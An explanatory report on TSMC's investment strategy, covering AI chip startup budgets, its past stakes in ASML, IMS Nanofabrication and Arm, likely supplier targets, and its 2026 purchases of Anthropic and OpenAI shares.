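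A startup can test its riskiest circuits on a shared wafer before committing to a full product. The foundry puts designs from several customers on one set of masks and splits the cost among them. TSMC calls this service CyberShuttle and says it cuts the cost of a prototype by up to 90 per cent. TSMC launches up to ten shared runs a month across its processes, according to TrendForce.

Shared runs have fixed dates. Europractice's *TSMC RUN SCHEDULE 2026* (2026), from a service that books places for European universities and companies, listed a 7-nanometre run with tape-out on 7 April and shipment around 6 August. Customers had to reserve a place by 23 December, more than seven months before the chips were due to ship. It was the only 7-nanometre run listed for the first half of the year, so a team that missed it would have to wait until July at the earliest for another. Runs on the older 16-nanometre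 process were scheduled every two months.

### From tape-out to volume orders

The startup needs its own masks for the product itself. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a full set for a leading process costs about $40 million. The first chips come back two to four months after tape-out. A packaging company then mounts them so that engineers can connect them to test boards, look for faults and run them hot for days to expose weak parts.

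The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, according to Wong and colleagues. Engineers can work around some faults in software and fix others by changing only a few masks. A full repeat on a leading process costs $50 million to $100 million and delays the product by 6 to 12 months. An established company can sell last year's chip in the meantime, but a startup has to pay its staff for those months without revenue.

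Software also has to be ready when the chip is. Customers will not buy an AI processor that cannot run their models, however fast it is. Programmers therefore start writing the software before the chip exists, using machines that imitate the chip at a much lower speed.

Once a startup orders in volume, it pays for wafers, memory and packaging months before its customers pay for finished processors. The consulting firm International Business Strategies once estimated that a 2-nanometre wafer would cost $30,000, according to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*. At that price, 1,000 wafers cost $30 million. They have room for about 60,000 chips of the largest size a lithography machine can print in one exposure, though some will be defective. The high-bandwidth memory beside each processor can easily cost more than the processor's own silicon.

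OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, gives an idea of the fastest possible schedule. OpenAI began hiring the team in mid-2024 and sent the design to TSMC about 16 months later, in November 2025, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026). An improved second version was in the fab by August 2026, but most of the planned output is not due until the end of 2027. OpenAI had plenty of money, an experienced partner in Broadcom and a guaranteed customer in itself. A startup with none of these should expect to take longer.

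### A budget for one AI chip

The budget below is for a 3-nanometre AI processor that 200 engineers work on for three years, including the time after tape-out. It assumes $300,000 a year per engineer for pay and overheads, and $20 million for packaging, test equipment and demonstration servers. It also assumes the test run costs a tenth as much as a full mask set, the best case under TSMC's claim of savings of up to 90 per cent. The other prices come from Kundojjala and colleagues.

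| Item | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Engineers, including software | $180 million |
| Design software, licensed blocks and verification | $48–90 million |
| One shared test run | $4 million |
| First full mask set | $40 million |
| One full repeat after faults | $50–100 million |
| Packaging, testing and demonstration servers | $20 million |
| **Total before volume orders** | **$342–434 million** |

If the first version works well enough to sell, the total falls to between $292 million and $334 million. A smaller team or an older process would reduce it further.

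IBS's own estimates are much higher. In May 2026, Synopsys used them to estimate that designing a single advanced AI chip costs $500 million to $875 million. With two or three tape-outs, it said, a company would spend $1 billion to $2.5 billion before shipping its first chip. That range roughly multiplies the full design cost by the number of tape-outs, but engineers don't redesign the whole chip to fix a fault. Counting the design cost once and adding one or two repeat tape-outs at $50 million to $100 million each gives roughly $550 million to $1.1 billion. Synopsys also sells products meant to reduce these costs, so it has a reason to emphasize them.

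IBS has revised such figures sharply before. In 2014 it put the cost of a 16- or 14-nanometre chip at about $310 million, but by 2018 it had cut that to $106 million, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?*. Its later figure of $725 million for a large 2-nanometre chip included $314 million for software and assumed a company that had to develop everything from scratch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, though hardly any startup works that way.

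The table's total of $342 million to $434 million is plausible for a careful company today, given what Innovium spent on chips that were simpler to make than a 3-nanometre AI processor with stacked memory. Innovium, which made chips for network switches, built its first one with $150 million. By the time Marvell bought it in 2021, it had raised $402 million in total and still had $145 million in cash.

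### How much AI changes the budget

虎嗅网 reported that AI is cutting chip design cycles of 18 to 24 months to less than a year. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens all sell AI agents for chip design, but Downing (2026) found in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that they mean different things by "autonomous". The startup Cognichip says its models can write, check and improve circuit code, with engineers choosing among the results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*.

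Jalapeño is the best-documented case. OpenAI (2026) said the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months and that its own models sped up parts of the work. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI also shrank two kinds of computing circuit on the chip by 8 and 10 per cent. AI was only part of the reason for the speed. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeño inference processor* noted that Broadcom reuses a lot of its circuitry from one customer's chip to the next. A startup can buy similar AI tools more easily than it can acquire Broadcom's library of tested circuits.

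If AI let the same 200 engineers finish in two years instead of three, the budget would fall by about a fifth, to between $266 million and $344 million. The saving would be less than a third because masks, packaging and repeats would cost as much as before. Part of it may also go to the software makers, since Kundojjala and colleagues say AI features can use three to five times as much metered software capacity per project. AI would save more if better checking made the first version good enough to sell.

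### How many startups $500 million could support

On the budget above, the investment company could fund one AI chip on its own, with $66 million to $158 million left over. It could not quite fund two, even on the faster AI-assisted schedule. By IBS's figures, $500 million would cover one design at the low end of the cost range and none at the high end.

As a minority investor, TSMC could spread the money across many more companies. It could buy 25 stakes of $20 million, each covering 5 per cent of a $400 million budget, or 12 stakes of $40 million, each covering 10 per cent. If it held back half the money for later rounds, it could back only half as many companies at the start. With VentureTech's usual first investment of $1 million to $3 million, it could back more than 160 companies, but each would get less than the price of one shared test run at 3 nanometres.

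Other investors would have to supply the remaining 90 or 95 per cent, and in 2026 they have been eager to. Etched, an American startup whose chips run AI models, announced in June that it had raised $800 million, most of it in a $500 million round that closed in December 2025 at a valuation of $5 billion. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street* that the backers included VentureTech and that Etched had signed $1 billion in sales contracts. London's Fractile raised $720 million in November at a valuation of $7 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *London’s Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation*).

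Fractile was worth $1.1 billion six months before its $720 million Series C and expects to ship commercial chips in 2027, according to Hart (2026) in *Fractile's $720M Series C Funds UK AI Chip for 2027 Launch*. Rojas (2026) reported in *A Seoul chip startup closed a $620 million round this fall* that the AI chip company's round nearly quadrupled its valuation to $2.9 billion. The Dutch company Axelera was in talks to raise $400 million nine months after a $250 million round, according to Dina (2026) in *Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M*.

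Companies like these don't need TSMC's cash. At Fractile's latest valuation, $20 million would buy about 0.3 per cent of the company, and the entire $500 million fund would buy about 7 per cent. Six months earlier, $20 million would have bought nearly 2 per cent.

Money is tighter for less prominent startups. TYLsemi, which designs custom AI chips, launched in July with $43 million (Wheatley, 2026, *Custom AI chip design startup TYLsemi launches with $43M in early-stage funding*). That would barely pay for one leading-edge mask set, with nothing left for engineers. Startups that fail to raise money rarely make the news, so the famous rounds make funding look easier to get than it is.

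### What TSMC's name is worth to other investors

TSMC's investment may be worth more to a well-funded startup as a signal than as cash. Most venture investors cannot judge whether a chip layout will work on a new manufacturing process, but TSMC's engineers can, so TSMC's decision to invest suggests that they found no obvious obstacle. The headline about Etched's funding mentioned the TSMC-linked fund but not Stripes, which led the $500 million round.

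Steve Fu, a partner at the venture firm Celesta, said at the Synopsys event that chip startups need "big brothers", large partners that have a product use in mind and are ready to buy. TSMC is only partly that kind of partner, because it can help a startup make the chip but, as a supplier, won't buy the finished processors for resale. An investment from a cloud company would give other investors better evidence of demand for the product.

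The signal also depends on how selective TSMC is. The Emerging Fund held only seven companies at the end of 2022, which made each choice noticeable. If the new investment company bought small stakes in 100 startups, other investors would learn less from each investment. They would learn least if TSMC mainly joined rounds that were already oversubscribed.

### Help that doesn't require a shareholding

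TSMC set up a North American team for startups in 2000, a year before it founded VentureTech. According to TSMC, the team advises young companies on production schedules, the choice of process and business models. TSMC reported nearly 1,000 startup customers over 22 years, or about 45 a year. It didn't report how many of them reached volume production, so the count is better evidence that startups can get access to TSMC than that they succeed.

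Since 2008 TSMC has also run an alliance of design-software makers, circuit-block suppliers and design firms. By 2022 its catalogue held more than 40,000 circuit blocks and other design components, many of them proven in silicon. A startup that licenses a proven block doesn't have to design it and reduces the risk of a $50 million repeat. TSMC also works with Silicon Catalyst, an incubator for semiconductor startups, through which very young companies can reach TSMC's engineers.

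Ambiq, founded in 2010 to make chips that use very little power, got more specialised help. Its chief executive credited TSMC's customised process technologies, and by 2022 Ambiq's chips were in more than 150 million devices. TSMC had a commercial reason to do this work even without a stake in the company, because Ambiq's chips would bring it wafer orders.

Ordinary startups lack early access to new processes. The largest customers, such as Apple, see a process at least three years before production and help shape it, according to Wong and colleagues. Ordinary customers get the design rules later and have to accept them as they are. A startup might value an earlier look, or faster handling of its first wafers, more than $20 million in cash. But if TSMC reserved such favours for companies it partly owned, other customers would have reason to object.

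### What founders gain and risk with a corporate investor

Research on corporate venture capital has concentrated on a problem of trust. An investor wants to see an invention before investing, but if a founder shows it to a large company in the same business, that company may copy it. *Limitations to Interorganizational Knowledge Acquisition* (Dushnitsky and Shaver, 2009) tested this on 1,646 startups that raised venture capital in the 1990s. Corporations were less likely to invest in startups from their own industry where patents and other legal protection were weak, and more likely to where protection was strong.

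*Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) studied the founders' side of 25 years of investments in five US technology industries. Founders accepted the risk of a powerful corporate investor when they needed something established companies were especially able to provide, notably large sums of money or manufacturing. They were also more willing when they could protect themselves by keeping key knowledge secret or waiting until their technology was further along.

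Park and Steensma (2012), in *When Does Corporate Venture Capital Add Value for New Ventures?*, studied how computer, semiconductor and wireless startups fared after receiving investment. Corporate money helped most when a startup needed specialised assets, such as particular manufacturing facilities, or worked in an uncertain market. But a tie to one corporation could make it harder to get such assets from others. Some of the apparent benefit may reflect corporations' skill in picking good startups.

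A foundry is an unusual case for the first study. Industry statistics class both TSMC and its customers as semiconductor companies, but TSMC doesn't compete with its customers and receives their finished layouts whether or not it owns shares in them. A founder who trusts TSMC to manufacture the chip has already accepted most of the risk that the layout might leak.

As an investor, though, TSMC may also see the startup's product plans, likely customers and remaining cash before tape-out. It could use some of this when negotiating wafer prices, since a supplier that knows a customer's margins and deadlines can better judge how much to charge. Founders can limit this risk by giving TSMC's investment team less information than a lead investor would get, and by barring the team from sharing it with the people who set prices. An AI chip startup can also withhold its software, which TSMC doesn't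 need to make the chip.

The findings on manufacturing fit TSMC better, except that a startup can order from TSMC without selling it shares. In the usual corporate deal, a startup may have to accept an investor to use that investor's factory. Founders dealing with TSMC therefore have less reason to accept unfavourable terms, at least while they can get enough wafers. The loss of alternatives that Park and Steensma describe may also matter less here, because moving a finished design to Samsung or Intel is expensive anyway. It would matter most to a startup that took TSMC's money before choosing a foundry, on condition that it chose TSMC.

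## TSMC's direct stakes in ASML, IMS Nanofabrication and Arm

VentureTech's funds buy small stakes in young companies. TSMC has also bought shares directly in established ones, including ASML in 2012 and both IMS Nanofabrication and Arm in 2023.

### ASML and the cost of new lithography machines

In 2012 ASML was working on two expensive improvements to its lithography machines, which project chip patterns onto wafers. One was the use of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose much shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. The other was support for wafers 450 millimetres across instead of 300. The larger wafers have 2.25 times the area, so a fab could get more than twice as many chips from each one.

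Both projects were risky, and few chipmakers were large enough to buy the results. In July ASML (2012) offered its largest customers up to 25 per cent of its shares if they also helped to pay for the research. Intel joined at once, and TSMC and Samsung followed in August. The programme's totals come from ASML (2012), and Intel's payment for shares is what remains after subtracting the other two:

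| Customer | Stake in ASML | Paid for shares | Research money |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Intel | 15% | about €2.5 billion | €829 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | €276 million |
| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | €276 million |
| **Total** | **23%** | **€3.85 billion** | **€1.38 billion** |

ASML promised the results to the whole industry, including chipmakers that paid nothing, so a small chipmaker could wait for them. TSMC had more to lose from a delay because its future processes depended on better machines. Shang-yi Chiang, then a co-chief operating officer of TSMC, said the rising cost of making wafers was among the biggest obstacles to progress in chips, according to TSMC (2012). TSMC also knew ASML well because it had helped the company develop immersion lithography, the previous generation of the technology.

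ASML passed the whole €3.85 billion it received for the shares on to its other shareholders and reduced their number of shares, which left the total number of shares about where it had been. Only the €1.38 billion went into development. The shares were probably compensation for the customers who had helped to pay for the research, since they would benefit if it succeeded and made ASML more valuable.

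In October 2012 ASML issued 20,992,625 shares for TSMC at a total price of €837.8 million, or €39.91 each (ASML, 2012). In January 2015 TSMC's chief financial officer, Lora Ho, told reporters that the company was selling 21 million shares at €62.59 each, according to CDRinfo's *TSMC Selling Sold ASML Stake* (2015). TSMC's gain at those prices comes to about €476 million, well above the €276 million it had promised for research.

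The sale took months, and in June 2015 TSMC still held 2.97 per cent of ASML, according to the Dutch financial regulator AFM's register entry, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, Ltd* (2015). TSMC's *Letter to Shareholders* gives the final gain as NT$22.1 billion, about 7 per cent of that year's net income. That is more than €476 million, which was worth roughly NT$17.5 billion in January 2015. Currency hedging or higher prices for the shares sold later could explain the difference.

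The 450-millimetre wafers never reached production, and fabs still use 300-millimetre ones. EUV became essential for advanced processes, but TSMC didn't use it in volume production until 2019, four years after selling its shares, so it got the main benefit as an ordinary customer. The research money may have sped up EUV development, but nobody can say by how much, because ASML had a strong incentive to finish the machines anyway.

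### Why the ASML shares carried limited votes

ASML was selling shares to three companies that competed with one another. If Intel could vote 15 per cent of the shares, TSMC might worry that Intel would get the newest machines first or find out what TSMC had ordered.

ASML therefore placed the shares with a Dutch foundation, which gave each customer depositary receipts. These carried the financial benefits of the shares but allowed voting only in exceptional circumstances. The customers also agreed not to sell during a lock-up period, and none could raise its holding above 19.9 per cent for six years. ASML said the limits on voting would protect its strategic and operational independence.

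The voting limits also suited TSMC. Its 5 per cent stake was too small to control ASML, and it had more to lose from Intel voting freely than it could gain by voting its own shares.

### IMS Nanofabrication, a supplier that belonged to Intel

IMS Nanofabrication, based in Vienna, makes the machines that draw circuit patterns on masks. Its machines use many electron beams at once because a single beam is too slow for the intricate masks that EUV needs. IMS introduced the first commercial machine of this kind in 2015, according to Intel (2023). Intel, an investor since 2009, bought the rest of the company in 2015.

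This left TSMC dependent on a supplier wholly owned by a competitor. Kevin Zhang said in 2023 that TSMC had worked with IMS since 2012 on mask writers for advanced processes.

In June 2023 Intel agreed to sell about 20 per cent of IMS to the investment firm Bain Capital, at a valuation of about $4.3 billion. In September TSMC approved up to $432.8 million to buy another 10 per cent, which implies about the same valuation. Bain had no use for a mask writer, so the matching valuations suggest that TSMC didn't pay extra for privileges as a customer. Intel (2023) mentioned no board seat or priority in deliveries for TSMC when it announced the sale.

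Intel kept about 70 per cent of IMS, so when TSMC buys a mask writer, about 70 cents of each dollar of profit on the sale goes to Intel and 10 cents to TSMC. Intel can also outvote TSMC and Bain together, and unless IMS keeps its order book from its owners, Intel could learn how quickly a rival is expanding its mask production. A minority owner can normally see a company's accounts and has some legal protection if the majority owner runs it for its own benefit. These rights go beyond what TSMC had as a customer, but they don't give it control of supply.

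Intel warned its investors that selling part of IMS to a competitor could harm IMS or Intel. But it also said the two sales would make IMS more independent, and IMS's customers, which include the world's largest chipmakers, may trust it more if Intel is not the only owner. Intel let a rival customer become a part-owner of IMS, whereas ASML had reassured rival customers by taking away their voting rights.

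TSMC has probably kept its IMS stake. At the end of June 2026 it held convertible preferred shares worth NT$13.8 billion, according to TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). That was $432.8 million at the exchange rate TSMC used that day, exactly the ceiling the board had set for IMS. The dollar value was the same a year earlier. If these are the IMS shares, TSMC has recorded no gain or loss on them. Preferred shareholders are usually paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closes, so TSMC may have some protection against a fall in IMS's value.

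### Arm

Many of TSMC's customers, including Apple, Nvidia and MediaTek, license processor cores from Arm. TSMC bought its Arm shares in September 2023, when SoftBank, Arm's Japanese owner, sold part of the company in an IPO.

TSMC's investment in Arm solved no obvious problem. Arm was profitable, and the money went to SoftBank. TSMC said it wanted to strengthen ties with customers across chip design and manufacturing, according to DIGITIMES. Its stake of about 0.2 per cent gave it practically no influence. Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Samsung, Google and MediaTek also invested. TSMC bought at the IPO price, as it later did with Anthropic. The purchase was mainly a friendly gesture, though it was also likely to make money.

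TSMC sold 850,000 Arm shares in February 2024 for about $102 million, enough to recover the cost of its entire stake. It sold the remaining 1,110,784 on 28 and 29 April 2026, according to a copy of the exchange filing at Washinmura (2026). At the IPO price of $51, the 1,960,784 shares in the two sales would have cost $99,999,984, which is $16 below the board's limit of $100 million.

TSMC sold the last shares for $207.65 each, or about $231 million in total, Lee reported for Reuters. TSMC therefore received about $333 million for its $100 million investment, a gain of $233 million in a little over two and a half years.

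Some analysts quoted by DIGITIMES thought TSMC made the final sale to separate itself from Arm, which was starting to sell its own processor, the AGI CPU, that could compete with chips from TSMC's large customers. The explanation is plausible, but TSMC had already sold 43 per cent of its Arm shares more than two years earlier, and a fourfold rise in price is reason enough to sell. TSMC continued to make chips with Arm's designs after both sales.

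### Are suppliers new to TSMC?

TSMC had already invested directly in its own suppliers. Parekh, citing an interview with Zhang in Nikkei Asia, wrote that the investment company would back them "for the first time", which is wrong if applied to TSMC as a whole. ASML sold machines to TSMC before, during and after TSMC's time as a shareholder, and IMS had worked with TSMC for more than a decade before TSMC bought its stake in 2023. Arm is a weaker example because it mainly licenses its designs to TSMC's customers.

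TSMC also owns parts of smaller manufacturers that work for it. At the end of June 2026 it held 39 per cent of Systems on Silicon Manufacturing Company (SSMC) in Singapore, and had bought NT$2.67 billion of goods from it in the previous six months. Vanguard, the Taiwanese foundry that worked with Monolithic Power, makes interposers for TSMC. These thin layers of wiring connect processors to memory in advanced packaging.

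The claim could still be true of TSMC's venture funds. All seven companies in the Emerging Fund at the end of 2022 were chip designers, and so customers or possible customers. The plan is also new if Zhang meant that TSMC would now look regularly for suppliers to invest in, rather than only when a particular deal came up. The investment company would also let TSMC buy into suppliers much smaller than ASML.

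TSMC's recent dealings with Vanguard make its interest in suppliers harder to interpret. In May 2026 it announced the sale of about 8.1 per cent of Vanguard to focus its resources on its core business (TSMC, 2026), yet six months later it was preparing to buy into other suppliers. The sale left TSMC with 19 per cent of Vanguard and raised about NT$24.3 billion ($760 million), which is more than the ceiling for the new investment company.

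TSMC said the sale would not affect its relationship with Vanguard, including the interposer work. If so, TSMC doesn't need a large stake to keep a supplier's cooperation. Owning shares makes more sense when a supplier needs money to expand or develop something TSMC will want later.

### Suppliers that could matter now

TSMC has not named any targets, but substrate makers seem the most likely, because Zhang named substrates as a bottleneck in November. A packaging line without enough substrates earns little, so extra supply could be worth far more to TSMC than a profit on the shares.

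TSMC's money would help a substrate supplier pay for a new factory only if TSMC bought newly issued shares and the supplier kept the cash. ASML returned TSMC's 2012 investment to its other shareholders, and TSMC's 2023 payments for stakes in IMS and Arm went to Intel and SoftBank, so similar purchases would not increase the supply of substrates.

Established substrate makers such as Ibiden and Unimicron may not want a powerful customer as a shareholder. They also supply other chip companies, which might fear that TSMC would get the first boards from a new plant. Limiting TSMC's voting rights, as at ASML, would ease some of that concern. Several customers could invest together, which would spread the cost but give TSMC a smaller claim on the output.

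The shortage may lie further up the supply chain. One Japanese company, Ajinomoto, makes much of the insulating film in advanced substrates, which also need special glass cloth. A new substrate plant would be of little use without these materials. A young company with an alternative film or glass would suit a $500 million fund better than a large substrate maker, since a modest sum could pay for a pilot line. This is a guess about where the money would be useful, and a new material can take years to pass a chipmaker's tests.

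Optical parts are a longer-term investment possibility. Links like those from Ayar Labs need lasers, which specialist companies make from materials other than silicon because silicon produces light poorly. If designers adopt optical links widely, demand for lasers could grow faster than production. TSMC could invest before a shortage begins, much as it supported EUV years before using it in volume.

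There is also strong evidence of a memory shortage. In July 2026 the research firm Omdia raised its forecast for 2026 semiconductor revenue growth to 94.1 per cent, as AI demand for memory and storage chips outran supply, according to I-Connect007. Parekh wrote in November that TSMC was considering a move into memory at Nvidia's request. But the investment company is far too small to change the output of SK hynix, Samsung or Micron. It could at most back a startup with a new kind of memory.

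TSMC paid €838 million for its ASML stake, excluding research funding, so a deal of that size would exceed the new fund's $500 million ceiling. Another purchase the size of IMS would use up most of the money. Unless TSMC adds more, the investment company is better suited to small makers of materials, optical parts or equipment than to the large companies whose products are scarce today.

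## The stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI approved at the same meeting

The board was much more specific about the stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI than about the investment company. It named both targets and specified the kind of shares and the most TSMC could pay.

The choice was unusual for TSMC, which, as Newtalk noted, had mostly invested in chip designers that might become customers. Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop the Claude and ChatGPT assistants, get most of their computing power from cloud companies. The cloud companies buy processors from designers such as Nvidia, or design their own, and TSMC makes the chips.

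### Common shares and preferred stock

The board approved common shares in Anthropic and preferred stock in OpenAI. Common shares are ordinary part-ownership, and their holders are the last to receive any money if the company fails. Preferred stock comes with extra rights, usually including the right to get the purchase price back before common shareholders receive anything. Private companies normally sell investors preferred stock, which normally turns into common stock at an IPO.

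If TSMC paid $500 million for OpenAI preferred stock at a $1.25 trillion valuation and another company later bought OpenAI for $600 billion, preferred stock on the usual terms would return the full $500 million. Common shares bought at the same price would return $240 million. This protection against loss would probably end if OpenAI went public, which is much more likely than a sale. TSMC has not disclosed the terms of its preferred stock.

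The directors agreed to buy the Anthropic stake at the IPO price before that price was set. It came out above the expected range and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Because the board had set its limit in dollars, the higher price reduced the number of shares TSMC got without raising the amount it paid.

### Anthropic's IPO and the $26 billion private placement

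Anthropic priced the IPO at $83 a share on 18 November, with trading due to start on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The sale closed on 20 November and covered 1.127 billion shares, including 147 million that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. The IPO raised about $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares, according to Anthropic (2026).

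TSMC bought its Anthropic shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers that, unlike a public offering, isn't registered with the securities regulator. Anthropic sold 313,253,007 shares this way for about $26.0 billion, at the IPO price. The other buyers were Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Google and Microsoft, which all supply chips or computing power for AI.

TSMC was the smallest of the seven buyers, Newtalk reported. Its 6,024,096 shares were less than 2 per cent of the placement, and the other six companies spent an average of $4.25 billion each. Nvidia had planned to invest roughly $10 billion, according to Parekh.

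TSMC's stake in Anthropic is about 0.03 per cent, according to webindia123's *TSMC invests USD 500 million in Anthropic* (2026), which matches the $1.5 trillion valuation. The same article put Anthropic's market value at only $1.44 trillion after the first day of trading, even though the share price had risen 17 per cent. The lower figure probably leaves out some shares that the higher one includes, such as those promised to employees. Excluding those shares, TSMC owns about 0.04 per cent.

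Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17. At the closing price TSMC had a paper gain of about $85 million, but it couldn't sell as freely as an investor who had bought in the IPO. TSMC holds a separate class of shares, Class N, while the Class A shares trade on Nasdaq. Under Rule 144, the US rule on reselling unregistered shares, buyers normally have to wait at least six months, in this case until about 20 May 2027. In exchange, TSMC got a guaranteed allocation in an offering that was in high demand.

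Anthropic did not explain in its closing announcement what rights Class N shares carry. Even if they include votes, TSMC's 0.03 per cent stake is too small to sway a decision. TSMC invested five times as much in Anthropic as it had in Arm, but its percentage stake is only about a sixth as large.

### What is known about the OpenAI purchase

TSMC's 19 November notice covered only Anthropic. It is not publicly known whether TSMC has bought its OpenAI stock, or at what price. 黃 pointed out that the board tied only the Anthropic purchase to an IPO, so the OpenAI approval shouldn't be read as a plan to buy at a public offering.

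Two days after the board meeting, OpenAI was reported to have raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The evidence is thin, because 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relied on a social media post about a CNBC report. The timing suggests that TSMC's money may be part of this round. If it is, and TSMC spends the full amount, it would supply about 3 per cent of the round and own about 0.04 per cent of OpenAI.

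| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Board's limit | $500 million | $500 million |
| Type of share | Common (Class N) | Preferred |
| Price per share | $83 | Not disclosed |
| Amount spent | $499,999,968 | Not disclosed |
| Share of the company | About 0.03% | About 0.04% if TSMC spends the limit at a $1.25 trillion valuation |
| Status | Placement closed on 20 November 2026 | Approved, no purchase confirmed |

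### Why TSMC wanted the shares

According to Parekh, Kevin Zhang told Nikkei Asia that the two stakes were part of a "reinforcing loop" that would build a richer, healthier and, he hoped, bigger ecosystem. He may have meant that better-funded AI developers rent more computing power, so cloud companies buy more processors and chip designers order more wafers from TSMC.

TSMC's money can do little to drive that loop. Anthropic received about $117.6 billion from the IPO and the placement together, and TSMC supplied 0.4 per cent of it. Anthropic could have built almost exactly as much computing capacity without TSMC's investment.

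The argument makes more sense for the suppliers as a group, since the placement supplied 22 per cent of Anthropic's new money. Shih Li-kang, a research manager at Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute, told the Taiwanese magazine *Business Today*, in an article that Newtalk republished, that TSMC, Nvidia and the cloud companies all need Anthropic and OpenAI to succeed. He said the two must raise enough to operate for at least two years, finish their data centres and pay for the computing equipment before they can become steadily profitable. He thought the best outcome for TSMC would be for them to pull ahead of Chinese competitors, one with businesses and the other with consumers, because American cloud companies would then keep their lead and continue buying chips that TSMC makes.

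Each supplier would benefit from a strong Anthropic even if the others paid for it. TSMC may have joined partly because its absence would have been noticeable in a group that included several of its largest customers. Its $500 million contribution fits that explanation because it was large enough to show support but small compared with what the others paid.

Taiwanese analysts put more weight on the information TSMC would gain. Institutional analysts cited by 三立新聞網 said the stakes would help TSMC understand how the computing needs of AI models are changing and plan its advanced processes and packaging accordingly. They compared the purchases with the Arm investment, in which TSMC also took a small stake without seeking control or a board seat. Wu Jin-rong, the industry veteran who described TSMC's earlier venture strategy, told *Business Today* that TSMC would get a clearer view of the end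 market.

The shares seem unlikely to provide that view. Anthropic is now a public company, and US rules restrict it from giving selected shareholders important information that it withholds from the rest. It can share confidential plans with a supplier that agrees to keep them secret, but TSMC could sign such an agreement without owning shares. Knowing those plans could also make it harder for TSMC to sell its stake, because trading on important nonpublic information is illegal.

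The two companies already have reason to talk to TSMC. *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing described the company's reliance on a few chip and memory makers, mainly in East Asia. A shareholding may make contact between senior managers easier. The benefit is modest, but $1 billion is only about four days of the nearly $90 billion in net profit that Wu thought TSMC could earn in 2026.

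### The two companies' own chips

Anthropic and OpenAI are both developing their own processors, which could make them much closer partners of TSMC. OpenAI is further along. An unnamed analyst quoted by *Business Today* said TSMC makes the first version of Jalapeño, the chip OpenAI developed with Broadcom, on a 3-nanometre process. Much less is public about Anthropic's project, including which foundry would make the chip.

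A custom chip can leave out features its owner doesn't need, and it lets an AI developer avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. TSMC already makes Nvidia's processors, so it gains less from the switch than it might appear. It also makes Google's and Amazon's AI chips, both of which Anthropic uses. The analysts cited by 三立新聞網 said that any of these designs brings TSMC work as long as the designer uses its advanced technology.

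TSMC still has reasons to encourage the projects. If Anthropic and OpenAI order chips of their own, TSMC has more large customers and depends less on Nvidia, a major source of its revenue. IO+ reported that Taiwanese commentators saw the stakes as a way to reduce that dependence and to give TSMC more leverage in allocating scarce capacity.

Early contact could also help TSMC win the contract to make Anthropic's chip before a rival foundry does. But Anthropic has no known obligation to use TSMC, and Samsung or Intel could still offer a better price or earlier delivery. TSMC's manufacturing record and available capacity will probably influence the choice far more than a 0.03 per cent shareholding.

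### Are chip suppliers paying for their own orders?

Critics of the AI boom worry about circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. The supplier's sales then look stronger than they would if the customer had to find the money elsewhere. Around 2000, telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel similarly lent customers money to buy their equipment. When many of those customers failed, the manufacturers lost the loans as well as future orders.

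TSMC's part in any such circle is small. C.C. Wei said in January 2026 that AI accelerators, the processors that do most of the computing in AI servers, made up a high-teens percentage of TSMC's 2025 revenue. That is about $22 billion to $24 billion at 30 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar, and the $1 billion approved for the two stakes equals 4 to 5 per cent of that. The proportion should be lower for 2026 because TSMC has grown quickly.

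Even this exaggerates the effect, since only a fraction of the $1 billion would come back to TSMC. AI developers also pay staff, and their spending on computing covers buildings, power equipment, memory and the profits of cloud companies and chip designers. If 10 cents of each dollar reached TSMC, which is probably generous, the two investments would produce about $100 million in orders, equal to four and a half hours of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

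The $1 billion is even smaller compared with what the two companies plan to spend on computing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years in November 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a lower target of about $600 billion by 2030. TSMC's $500 million would cover less than 0.1 per cent of that. Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, and TSMC's investment equals less than 2 per cent of that contract. Both companies' plans have probably changed since, but not by enough to make TSMC an important source of funding.

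Circular financing is a more serious concern for suppliers as a group, and especially for Nvidia, which has invested far more in AI companies. If part of a $26 billion placement is spent on Nvidia's chips, some of the resulting orders reach TSMC, regardless of who invested the money. TSMC is therefore exposed to circular financing mainly through its customers' investments.

If Anthropic and OpenAI cut their spending, cloud companies would buy fewer processors, and Nvidia would order fewer wafers from TSMC next time. People who reject the claim that TSMC is buying its own sales often point out that chip designers pay TSMC, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not. Nvidia owes TSMC for wafers whether or not an AI developer pays its cloud bill, and it has many other customers. This makes the claim hard to argue, but only for orders TSMC has already received.

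Jalapeño weakens the reply a little. The unnamed analyst told *Business Today* that the chip makes OpenAI, in effect, a direct customer of TSMC. That may overstate the change, because in projects like this Broadcom usually orders the wafers and sells the finished chips to its client. If OpenAI or Anthropic later ordered directly from TSMC, TSMC would be both a shareholder in the company and its direct supplier.

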